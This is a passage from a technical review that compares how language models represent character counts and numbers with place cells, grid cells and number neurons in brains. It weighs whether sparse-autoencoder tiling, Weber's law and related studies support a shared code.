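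Token length plays the role of speed in a text. A line of long words reaches 40 characters in fewer tokens than a line of short ones. Haiku's counting heads start from the number of tokens and correct for length, so the count features could easily reflect a mixture of token and character counts too. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the features only against characters. Plotting them separately for lines with long and short tokens would show how complete the correction is and would require no new technique. On present evidence, the closest biological counterpart may be a hippocampal cell that tracks the distance run since a starting point, rather than a place cell or a time cell in the strict sense.

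This weakens the comparison with place cells in particular. If the features resemble place cells, time cells and boundary vector cells about equally well, the resemblance isn't good evidence for one over the others. The widening slightly favours time cells.

### How a dictionary makes bumps

The features' tuning curves depend on the sparse dictionary as well as on Haiku, and there is a simple argument that a dictionary will give almost any curved representation tuning like a place cell's.

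In the dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used, each feature takes a dot product with the activation vector and is active only if the result exceeds a threshold. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, borrow the term "receptive field" from neuroscience for the set of activations on which a feature is active. They show that for encoders of this type it is always a half-space, that is, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Now suppose that the activations lie on a circle, at an angle x that represents the count. For a feature whose direction points at the angle x₀, with threshold c, a simple version of the activation is

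max(0, cos(x − x₀) − c).

This is a bump centred on x₀ that falls to zero at an angular distance of arccos(c) on either side. With c = 0.8, for example, the feature is active within 37 degrees of its preferred value. On a straight line, the same kind of feature would give a ramp that starts at some point and keeps rising. So a flat cut through a curve produces a limited receptive field even when the measured system has no cells or place code.

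Features could in principle divide the circle in other ways, so it matters what training produces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders only on points on a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature covered an arc, and adding features shortened the arcs and slightly improved the training objective. The features' tuning curves would look like those of place cells on a circular track, even though the data came from neither a brain nor a language model.

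Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined continuous or cyclical concepts such as temperatures, years and days of the week. The activations form smooth curves and surfaces, which the features divide into overlapping local pieces. The paper compares these results to neural tuning curves. However, different autoencoders divide the days of the week along differently shaped borders, so the shape of a feature's receptive field depends partly on the autoencoder. Most of the autoencoders also had features that activate for years with the same last digit. These features look more like a repeating pattern than like a place cell with one field.

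However, a dictionary does not always cut a smooth curve into pieces, and the objection goes too far if it claims otherwise. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the autoencoders stopped tiling. Gurnee and colleagues describe the length of the count vector as the model's confidence in its count, so Haiku's representation may also vary in distance from the centre, yet the dictionary still tiled it.

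In artificial data with known curves and surfaces, Bhalla and colleagues found that how features represented a curve depended on how many the autoencoder could use at once. With about four, a small fixed group of features could reconstruct a whole curve, all of them contributing along its length. With more, many overlapping features reconstructed the curve together, and each was less specific. With fewer, unrelated groups of features covered different parts. Changing this setting can therefore change how much the features resemble place cells, even on the same data.

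Michaud and colleagues had a related worry, that a large dictionary might use most of its features for ever finer pieces of a few common curves. In a simulation of the extreme case, a dictionary with 100 million features captured only 3 million different things. They don't know whether real dictionaries do this. Gurnee and colleagues think theirs don't, at least for the character count, because larger dictionaries didn't divide the line more finely. That is more reassuring about the number of pieces than about their shape, since all the dictionaries came from the same method and would share its bias.

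### What the causal tests can answer

The interventions on Haiku avoid the objection in one way, because the researchers found the six directions that hold the count by averaging activations, without using the dictionary. The choice of dictionary can't have produced the effects of deleting or patching those directions, so the count isn't an artefact of the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues have similar evidence for other concepts in Llama. For instance, when they moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

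But these interventions test the curve, whereas the comparison with place cells is about the individual features along it. The results would be the same if one divided the six-dimensional subspace into ten features or twenty, or described it without features. The interventions support the claim that Haiku uses a representation of position, but they neither support nor weaken the claim that this representation is a place-like code.

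Bhalla and colleagues explain why changing the ten features one at a time could give misleading results. If a feature is only a local piece of a curve, increasing it alone pushes the activation off the curve, to a point that no real text produces. The experiment could then fail even though the model uses the count, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the feature's preferred position.

A better reply to the objection relies on parts of the model that exist without a dictionary. The boundary heads have overlapping response curves, so the tiling is in the model's own attention heads, though a layer has only about three such heads. The averages also provide some support because, apart from the ringing, the similarity between the vectors for two counts falls quickly as the counts get further apart, as it would in a population of cells with overlapping fields.

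Once we know that the count lies on a strongly curved path, the features' bumps add very little evidence for a shared code. The dictionary would probably have found such bumps whether or not the brain uses a similar code, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The remaining evidence is in the curve and the attention heads. Brain cells don't have quite the same problem, because a place cell exists before anyone analyses it. But researchers still decide which cells to call place cells, and that choice matters a great deal.

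### Place cells in networks that recognize objects

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cells in networks designed for recognizing objects in photographs rather than for navigation. These included the convolutional network VGG-16 and a vision transformer. They built a virtual room, placed a camera at 289 locations on a square grid, and captured 24 views at each location, 15 degrees apart. They fed the resulting 6,936 images to the networks.

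Many units in these networks met standard criteria for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way. Most of the units responded to a mixture of these properties, as many hippocampal neurons do. A linear decoder could also estimate the camera's location, direction and distance to the nearest wall, even for locations that were not in its training data. These results all appeared to some extent in untrained networks with random weights.

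Luo and colleagues next removed the units that looked most like place cells and retrained the location decoder on the rest. The error hardly changed, even when they removed a large share of these units, and removing the same number of random units had about the same effect. Removing the units that had contributed most to the decoder increased the error more. They conclude that place, border and head-direction cells may be inevitable in any sufficiently complex system and may have no special role in knowing where one is.

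Two photographs taken a step apart in the same room are similar, so a unit whose response changes gradually with the image will also respond gradually to changes in location. If it responds strongly enough in one region, it has a place field, which makes such fields less surprising. The criterion was also generous, since a field could cover up to half of the area.

The second part is more doubtful. A retrained decoder can recover the same information from elsewhere in the network, which shows that the information is widespread, but not what would happen to an animal that lost its place cells and couldn't retrain whatever reads them. Also, these networks depend entirely on the current image, while real place cells can keep firing in the right places after the lights go out. The journal eLife, which published the study with its reviews, judged the findings important but the evidence for the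 conclusion incomplete.

Still, the result affects how surprising a place-like unit should be. The earlier illustration used a probability of 0.6 for limited, overlapping fields if Haiku and the hippocampus don't share a code. If random networks often have such units, 0.6 may be too low. Raising it to 0.8 lowers the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 1.1, and a prior probability of 0.2 then rises only to 0.22.

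This number may not apply to Haiku, because text doesn't change smoothly as a walk through a room does. Neighbouring tokens can have completely different lookup vectors, and no feature can be tuned to the count until the model has learned to compute it. Place-like features for characters may therefore be rarer in untrained language models than place-like units are in untrained image networks. The study weakens the comparison more on the biological side, because it suggests that being place-like isn't very distinctive.

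### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells would be a more distinctive match. Like border cells, they are in the medial entorhinal cortex, but each fires at many locations, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Nobody claims that Haiku has any. They are relevant here because researchers have argued longest over them about whether brain-like units in an artificial network are evidence about the brain, and some researchers have counted how often the resemblance fails to appear.

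Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help with path integration, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to do this. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry information from one step to the next. Some of the units developed grid-like patterns, and others resembled border cells. In the same year Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the activity of simulated place and head-direction cells from the animal's movements. About a quarter of the units in one layer had hexagonal patterns like those of grid cells. A hexagonal pattern is specific and unexpected, so this looked like strong evidence that path integration is why brains have grid cells.

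Early results suggested that the details of training mattered. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found hexagonal patterns in a similar network only when it learned slowly and they strictly limited the size of each update. Faster learning produced square grids. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, no clear grid appeared, though the network still learned its task well. They also reported grid-like firing in a network that processed single images and had no memory, so path integration can't be necessary for such firing.

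Li and colleagues' claim that grid cells extend to non-spatial tasks is weaker. They arranged pictures of digits and objects on a flat map and trained a network to predict each picture's position on it, which made the task spatial. The units then had scattered spots of activity without a hexagonal arrangement, so the results don't fit the paper's title well.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the training settings and how the networks had to report their position. Nearly all of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended mainly on the form of the simulated place cells used as training targets. Schaeffer and his co-authors argue that the form that worked best isn't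 realistic, and that earlier researchers had in effect built grid cells into their networks.

This greatly reduces what a single success can tell us. Suppose that each choice of settings has a one-in-ten chance of producing grid units, whatever the reason brains have them. A team that tries 22 independent settings then has a chance of

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

of finding at least one network with grids. If path integration really were sufficient, success would be practically certain, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. And if it were sufficient, far more than a tenth of the successful networks should have had grid units, so the sweep as a whole counts strongly against that hypothesis.

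Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied the same year. They had already published a mathematical theory of when such networks form hexagonal grids. Roughly, the simulated place cells must have an inhibitory ring around their fields, and the units' firing rates can't be negative. They argued that this theory correctly predicted which networks in the sweep formed grids. If so, the 10 per cent reflects how many of the tested networks met the conditions, and has little to do with luck.

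This is a good reply to the charge that grid units are fragile. The theory predicted specific successes and failures, and the match with the results raises its likelihood ratio considerably. But the match supports only the narrower hypothesis that these targets and this constraint together produce grids. It doesn't show that the brain meets the same conditions, and the most disputed condition is the use of simulated place cells with inhibitory rings. Both groups can be right about their networks and still disagree about entorhinal cortex.

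A more recent model removes the simulated place cells. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units to predict the next sensory observation from noisy, partly hidden observations and signals about its own movement, without any information about its location. Half of the units received this input directly, and the other half received only signals from other units. They also imposed Dale's law, the biological rule that a neuron either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them.

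After training, the researchers counted 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. The place-like units appeared earlier in training, as place cells appear before grid cells in young rats. In ten repetitions with different random starting points, the number of place-like units hardly varied, with a mean of 299 and a standard deviation of 5. The number of grid-like units averaged 30, with a standard deviation of 19. It also depended heavily on the required grid score. Lowering that threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the original network's count from 58 to 542.

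Wang and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks with different amounts of noise, hidden input and memory decay. Place-like units appeared under nearly all these conditions. Grid-like patterns were more common with more noise and disappeared when too much of the input was hidden. In further tests, removing Dale's law reduced the 58 grid-like units to 3. Both types still appeared without the movement signals, since successive observations already show how the animal has moved.

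The model is evidence that a network can develop grid cells without targets that resemble place cells, which addresses one of the main complaints about the earlier work. It can't show why brains have grid cells, because the biological constraints seem to matter at least as much as the task. The network also produced grids of only one scale, whereas real grid cells come in several.

The place-like units are the more relevant result for Haiku because, as the researchers point out, predicting the next observation resembles the training of language models. If learning to predict from smoothly changing input reliably produces such units, this shared pressure could explain why Haiku and the hippocampus have similar tuning. The units raise the likelihood ratio for this hypothesis only a little, however, because the random networks of Luo and colleagues show that prediction isn't necessary. Since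 place-like units appear under almost any conditions, we can't infer from them which mechanism produced them. A pattern that depended on the conditions, as the grids do, would be better evidence, but only if researchers also reported the networks that lacked it.

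## Number representations in models and in brains

Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening fields of Haiku's position features with the brain's representation of number, citing a 2003 article by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene on the "logarithmic mental number line" and a 2004 brain-imaging study by Manuela Piazza and her co-workers. Both papers are about how monkeys or people perceive the number of dots they see, and it isn't obvious that the fields for a count of characters should widen for the same reason or at the same rate.

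### Weber's law and the mental number line

In the 1830s, the physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people notice between two weights is proportional to the weights. If n is a magnitude and Δn the smallest noticeable difference, then

Δn / n = k,

where k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 for groups of dots can just distinguish 10 dots from 12, or 50 from 60, but not 50 from 52. Something similar holds for written digits. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people take longer to decide which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value.

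Dehaene's explanation is that the brain places n at log n on an internal scale, with the same amount of noise everywhere. For small differences,

log(n + Δn) − log n ≈ Δn / n,

so people need the same relative difference at every size. Young children and people with little schooling do tend to space numbers logarithmically when asked to place them on a line, and schooling makes the spacing more even, as AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) recount in *Number Representations in LLMs*. The psychologists Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman prefer a different explanation, in which the scale is evenly spaced but the noise grows in proportion to n. This is known as scalar variability. It predicts the same Δn, so experiments on what people can distinguish don't easily decide between the two. In a language model, though, researchers can measure the spacing and the noise separately.

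In 2003 Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller reported recordings from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys trained to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. Many neurons had a preferred number. On an ordinary scale, their tuning curves had a longer slope towards larger numbers and got wider as the preferred number grew. On a logarithmic scale, the curves were nearly symmetrical and about equally wide. Dehaene's article was a commentary on these results, which he took to support the logarithmic line. But Nieder and Miller also tried power scales such as the square root, which fitted better than the ordinary scale too. With numbers as small as theirs, a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a strongly compressed power law.

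Piazza and her co-workers looked for similar tuning in people. They repeatedly showed the same number of dots until the response in the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, declined. When they changed the number, the response recovered, and the recovery depended on the ratio of the new number to the old one.

In 2018 Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, of neurosurgical patients who did simple calculations with dots and with numerals. Some neurons were tuned to the number of dots and a separate group to the numeral. In 2023 the same researchers found a boundary at around four. Neurons that preferred smaller numbers were sharply tuned, and above four the tuning got coarser as the numbers grew. So even for dots, a single rule for how tuning widens with number doesn't seem to cover the whole range.

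### Three quantities called number

The number of items in view, the value of a written numeral and a running count are different quantities, and the evidence for each is separate, both in brains and in models. These findings are easy to confuse because they are all about "number".

| Quantity | Brains and behaviour | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Items in view | Neurons tuned to a number of dots | Number-selective units in image networks |
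| Value of a written numeral | Separate neurons for numerals; slower comparison of close digits | Representations of number tokens in language models |
| Running count | Neurons that follow a sequence; errors in counted key presses | The character count in Haiku |

Haiku's character count belongs in the last row, whereas the works that Gurnee and colleagues cite belong in the first. A 2006 study by Nieder, Ilka Diester and Oana Tudusciuc gives some reason to connect the two. They recorded neurons in monkeys that saw dots either all at once or one after another. While the monkeys were viewing the dots, different neurons in the intraparietal sulcus responded in the two conditions. Once the display was complete, another group of neurons represented the total regardless of how the dots had appeared. Haiku needs its character count at every token, so the count never reaches such a final stage,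 and the neurons active during the sequence are the better comparison.

### Number units in image networks

In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Nieder looked for number neurons in a convolutional network that had learned only to classify objects in photographs. They showed the network images of 1 to 30 dots, controlling for features such as the total area of the dots. Of the 37,632 units in the layer they examined, 3,601 responded selectively to one number. These units' tuning curves overlapped, were wider for larger preferred numbers and were more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as in monkeys. The researchers suggested that a sense of number could arise from the ordinary workings of the visual system.

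Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu objected in 2020 that Nasr and his co-authors had used too few images for so many units, and that the same analysis would find number units in a network with random weights. At a significance level of 1 per cent, chance would produce about 376 false positives, roughly a tenth of the units Nasr's team found, so chance alone cannot explain the result. But a unit also had to show no detectable response to the other features of the display, and such a response is easy to miss with few images. A unit could therefore pass as a number detector while responding partly to something else.

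In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in an untrained network. They concluded that number tuning can arise without learning, which might explain why newly hatched chicks can already distinguish small numbers. They attributed the tuning to units in the network's earlier layers, some of which respond more as the number of dots increases, while others respond less. A later unit that adds up a suitable mixture of both can respond most to a number in between. Random weights provide plenty of these mixtures, so the network doesn't need training.

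Joonkoo Park and David Huber showed in 2022 that an even simpler network becomes sensitive to number without learning. Its units respond to local contrast, and the network divides each unit's response by the activity around it, a common operation in the visual system. This division evens out differences in the size and spacing of the dots. Such work makes it plausible that the first stages of vision supply a rough signal for number in animals as well as in networks.

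However, the units that are selective for number before training may not be the basis of what a network later learns. In 2023 Percy Mistry and colleagues trained a network modelled on the visual and parietal cortex to recognize numbers of dots. Training greatly changed the tuning of its units, and the units that had been selective beforehand were not critical to the trained network's representation of number. Similarly, the most place-like units in object-recognition networks were not needed to estimate location.

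Number tuning that widens for larger numbers is therefore not very surprising in a network that processes images, whether or not the network works like a brain. More dots in an image produce more contrast for the units to add up, even with random weights. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a token's integer ID has no such relation to the number the token represents.

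### How language models represent numerals

Researchers have studied written numerals in language models more than any other quantity, and their findings seem to conflict. Some find that models space numbers logarithmically, others find even spacing, and some find that models store each digit separately. Differences in which numbers the studies used and what they measured explain much of the disagreement.

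AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six models lists in which each number was followed by an equals sign and the same number again. The last number was followed only by the equals sign, and they recorded the activations there. They took numbers from groups around successive powers of ten, reduced the activations to the single direction of greatest variation, and measured how the gaps between groups grew along it. Each gap would be ten times as large as the one before if the numbers were evenly spaced, and the same size, a growth factor of 1, if the spacing were logarithmic. The measured factors ranged from 0.54 to 1.33. The numbers were almost perfectly in order in five of the models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the rank correlation was only 0.41.

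When the researchers instead chose the direction that best tracked the number's value, the factors ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. They conclude that only the first method shows systematic compression, although five of the six factors from the second method are also well below 10.

A more serious problem is that each group has about one digit more than the last, so a number's logarithm and its length in digits are nearly the same variable. As a control, the researchers also tested random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, the growth factor was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers, and the letter strings were nearly as well ordered by length as the numbers were by value. The direction accounted for about half as much of the variation among letter strings as among numbers, so the numbers do have more structure. But in at least one model, the spacing itself could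 come from string length.

Fangwei Zhu, Damai Dai and Zhifang Sui (2025) concluded from linear probes that models encode the value of numbers linearly. This result does not rule out a curved or logarithmic encoding, because a linear probe can succeed on a curved representation, as it does with Haiku's character count, and a logarithm is nearly straight over a short range. Their probes were also less precise for longer numbers.

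A different objection applies to both conclusions. Levy and Geva (2024) noticed that when models get arithmetic wrong, their answers tend to have a wrong digit rather than be close in value, such as 732 rather than 630 when the right answer is 632. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, they report evidence from probes and interventions that models represent each digit on its own circle, with 9 next to 0. We wouldn't expect a brain that represents how many dots it sees to make such mistakes, because a group of dots has no digits.

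Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined circles and a line in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied additions of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T),

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, the period of 10 gives the last digit, and the linear term gives the overall size. The result is a generalized helix. To add b to a, the models appear to rotate the circles for a by the angles for b, much as one moves the hand of a clock forward.

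They tested this by taking a prompt with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with one built from the helix for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the score for the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual activation and 3.09 for a smooth polynomial with as many terms. So GPT-J uses the periodic part to add. For integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, however, the helix did worse than an equally large set of principal components, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, where numbers get a third digit. The helix seems suited to addition with small numbers but isn't a complete account of how these models represent numbers.

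Other work suggests that periodic structure is common. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (2025) reports similar sinusoidal representations in different families of models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also finds periodic components across the models it studies, but finds that a linear boundary can separate classes of numbers only with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimizers. In models trained only on addition, even the periodic components depended on the tokenizer. The two parts of the helix may therefore have different causes.

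The helix for numerals is different from the one for the character count. Its periods of 10 and 100 come from decimal notation, whereas the period of the character-count helix in Llama-3.1-8B probably reflects the range of counts the researchers analysed. The numeral helix also has no obvious counterpart in the brain. The human recordings used only single digits, so they couldn't have shown whether any neuron responds to every number that ends in 7.

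In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested this behaviourally by asking models how similar pairs of integers were. The answers fit a mixture of logarithmic distance in value and edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. For example, 99 and 100 are very close in value, but their strings share no characters. Prompts that made the context clearer reduced the influence of the strings but never removed it. People can also read "911" as either an amount or a telephone number, but this ambiguity doesn't arise for neurons that respond to the number of dots.

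The evidence for a smooth number line is weaker in ordinary text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) took numbers from web documents and considered only their order of magnitude, from units to hundreds of millions. The average representations of the nine orders of magnitude formed no coherent curve in two Gemma-2 models or in Qwen3-4B, and it took between four and five directions to capture 90 per cent of the variance. In the Gemma models, which had sparse dictionaries available, 6 to 12 of the top 20 features were selective for some order of magnitude, but their tuning curves were erratic and none rose or fell steadily. Linear probes could still predict the order of magnitude moderately well, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new examples.

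They did report tuning like that of place cells for the depth of nested brackets, a running count that goes both up and down. But the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and most of the variation came from the difference between being inside and outside brackets, so this is hardly a number line either.

### A preregistered test of logarithmic geometry

The most thorough comparison with the psychology of number is *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, a March 2026 preprint by a single author, Cacioli. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and analyses, publishing them before collecting the data, and reported failures as well as successes. The preprint mainly examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct later.

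Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity", recorded the activations at the number, and averaged them over the sentences. Cacioli did the same with 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 distances, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. For each layer, Cacioli then measured how far apart every pair of averages lay and checked whether these gaps followed the differences between the values or between their logarithms.

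Logarithmic distances fitted better than linear ones in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers. Rank correlations with the logarithmic prediction ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama, the best layers had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.14 to 0.32 with the linear one. Cacioli also fitted power scales, which did slightly better than the logarithm for durations in 9 of Llama's 16 layers. The results are therefore strong evidence against even spacing, but weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale in particular.

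The 96 combinations are closer to six independent findings, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and each kind of magnitude used the same values throughout. Of the 17 numbers above 9, all but one end in zero, so a circle for the last digit would hardly affect the distances between them. The study is therefore only weak evidence against the circles of Levy and Geva or the short periods of Kantamneni and Tegmark. A model could have both a logarithmic scale for overall size and circles for the digits. Controls make it unlikely that the number of digits explains the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the number by itself accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances, and the number of digits for only 8 to 15 per cent.

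The study also counted whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million web documents. Small numbers were much more common. Across about six million mentions, the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n to the power −0.77. According to efficient coding, a system should represent more common values more precisely, so Cacioli proposes that the statistics of text produce the logarithmic geometry. But the documents came from OpenWebText, a public corpus that is at best a sample of the models' training data. The study also did not train a model on text with a different distribution of numbers, so the connection is only a correlation.

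### Geometry without the matching behaviour

If the models used a logarithmic scale as people do, their judgments should follow Weber's law. To test this, Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger. The main task mixed formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so the models couldn't just compare digits.

| Task | Llama, correct answers | Mistral, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
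| Quantities in different formats | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Approximate arithmetic | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Quantities in a short context | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Pairs of numerals | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% |

On the main task, Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio of the quantities. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.36 was wider than that range. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. Qwen's Weber fraction was 0.18, but its confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53.

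Llama also matches people less well when accuracy is compared across the full range of ratios. Suppose a person needs a difference of 20 per cent to be right three times out of four, and their estimates have the usual bell-shaped noise on a logarithmic scale. This person would be right about 57 per cent of the time when one quantity is 5 per cent larger, and practically always when it is three times as large. Llama was right 75.2 per cent of the time in the first case and 89.2 per cent in the second. Its accuracy depends much less on the ratio than a person's does, and it makes mistakes on pairs that no person would find difficult. Many of these mistakes may be failures to convert an expression such as "three dozen" into a number.

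Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their representations had logarithmic geometry. Cacioli takes this to show that geometry doesn't guarantee competence. However, the questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the magnitudes. The preregistered plan was to switch to a single unit if representations of equal magnitudes in different units were dissimilar. They were, but the study didn't make the switch, so either explanation is still possible.

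Mistral's chance performance on pairs of numerals is also hard to interpret. The study attributes it to a faulty connection between the model's representation of number and its answers. But both models scored above 97 per cent in a separate experiment that also had them compare numerals, so the failure probably has more to do with the form of the question.

In that separate experiment, the preregistered causal test, Cacioli changed the activations along a direction that predicted the logarithm of the number, to see whether the answers changed. The models' accuracy was so close to perfect that there was little room for change, and the test failed. Cacioli then repeated it with the harder questions as an exploratory analysis. In Llama's layer 5, changing the magnitude direction shifted the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, 4.1 times as much as changing a random direction. In layer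 23, where the geometry was most clearly logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction.

This would mean that the layers with the clearest number line are not the ones that matter for the comparison. But the evidence is fairly weak. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, the probe that defines the direction fits perfectly in every layer, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The article also gives two different sizes for the effect in layer 23, 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text, and only the second matches the reported ratio of 1.2. In Mistral, the effect was 2.9 times that of a random direction in the earlier layer and 2.3 times in the later one, which is a fairly small difference.

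Only one of the seven preregistered hypotheses, the one about logarithmic geometry, succeeded in both models. Those about Weber-like behaviour, precision, changes between layers, effects of distance and ratio, and causal relevance failed in at least one model, and the seventh couldn't be evaluated because the results for durations and distances were poor. The failure on precision may not be informative, since the study defined precision as the inverse of the distance between neighbouring numbers, although a larger distance ought to make numbers easier to distinguish. The results support a shared code for numerals in one respect, compressed spacing, but don't show that models use this code as people do.

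### Spacing and noise

A month later, in a second preregistered preprint, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) used the same five sentences to measure how widely the activations for each number spread around their average. If the spread is proportional to n to the power α, scalar variability corresponds to α = 1. In all 48 combinations of three models and 16 layers, α was slightly negative, so larger numbers had less spread. Averaged over the layers, α was between −0.03 and −0.05 for the whole activation, and between −0.09 and −0.21 along the main direction of magnitude.

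Cacioli concludes that the models have the geometry of biological number representations but the opposite kind of noise. The conclusion about geometry is fair, but the one about noise depends on a questionable prediction. Logarithmic spacing and proportional noise are alternative explanations of Weber's law. If a system had both, with noise that grew in proportion to n on a logarithmic scale, its smallest noticeable difference would grow with n², rather than in proportion to n as Weber's law requires. On a logarithmic scale, the law requires constant noise (α = 0).

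With spacing that shrinks as 1/n and noise proportional to n^α, the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to

n^(1 + α).

Along the main direction, α averages −0.19 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gives an exponent of 0.81. The smallest noticeable difference would then grow by a factor of about 3.1 between 25 and 100, a moderate departure from the factor of 4 that Weber's law predicts. For the whole activation, the noise is nearly constant, as Dehaene's account assumes.

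The spread across five sentences probably doesn't measure noise, since models lack the trial-to-trial noise of neurons. It reflects how much the sentence changes the representation of the number. The spread was closely related to how common each number is in text, with a rank correlation of about 0.84, and Cacioli suggests that common numbers occur in more varied contexts. The result is about numerals, which a model reads all at once. When a model has to build up a count over many tokens, errors can accumulate, which is another reason for the count to become less precise.

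### What the widening of the count would mean

Suppose that the fields of the position features are as wide as Weber's law requires. Their width is then proportional to the count, and a field at 100 characters should be

100 / 25 = 4

times as wide as one at 25. Now suppose instead that Haiku makes a small error on the length of each token, that the errors are independent, and that the fields are as wide as the total error. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. Four times as many characters means about four times as many tokens, and the field at 100 should be

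√4 = 2

times as wide.

People show both patterns, depending on whether they count. In 2001 Sara Cordes and colleagues asked adults to press a key a certain number of times while either counting aloud or repeating the word "the" so that they couldn't count. Without counting, the spread in the number of presses was proportional to the target, as in Weber's law. When people counted aloud, the spread grew more slowly than the target, as expected if they occasionally skipped or repeated a number. So a factor of 2 in Haiku would look more like counting, and a factor of 4 more like estimating.

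Gurnee and colleagues show the widening in plots but don't report its rate, and the few ranges they state in numbers are too rough to calculate one. The earliest range is even slightly wider than the later ones. This doesn't contradict the overall trend, since the ranges are approximate and all lie in the first half of the line, but it doesn't support proportional widening either.

The widening is unlikely to come from the sparse dictionary alone, because the 150 logistic probes also have wider fields for later counts. If the researchers broke down the probes' average error of 5 characters by count, they could settle whether error grows in proportion to the count or with its square root. Assuming counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, proportional growth implies errors of about 1.4 characters at a count of 25 and 5.8 at 100, while square-root growth implies about 2.9 and 5.8. The two predictions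 agree at 100, so the difference would show up early in the line.

Other measurements suggest that the spacing of the counts, as opposed to the noise, isn't strongly compressed. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the curve in Haiku with sines and cosines, which assume even spacing. These explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, the best possible choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sinii and Balagansky measured the angle of the count as it moves around its helix. A straight line fitted the angle against the count with an R² of 0.983. The R² would have been about 0.8 if the angle had followed the logarithm of the count, and about 0.96 if it had followed the square root. So the count in Llama is spaced much more evenly than Dehaene's number line. However, the angle uses only the first two directions of the curve, and the straight line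 fitted less well in Gemma-2-9B (R² of 0.93) and GPT-2 (0.89).

If the spacing is nearly even, most of the widening has to come from errors in the count. It could then be quite modest. Averaging a feature's response over many texts blurs its tuning curve, because the model overestimates the count in some texts and underestimates it in others. If w₀ is the standard deviation of the underlying field and σ that of the error, the blurred field has a standard deviation of

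√(w₀² + σ²).

If w₀ is fixed at 6 characters and the square-root errors are 2.9 and 5.8, the field at 100 is only 1.25 times as wide as the one at 25. With independent errors, this ratio can therefore be at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if the underlying field adds no width of its own.

Even a factor of 4 wouldn't establish a logarithmic code. If a text uses unusually long words and Haiku's correction for token length is incomplete, the errors on successive tokens all go in the same direction, so the total error grows in proportion to the count. That would produce Weber's law through a mechanism closer to scalar variability than to Dehaene's number line.

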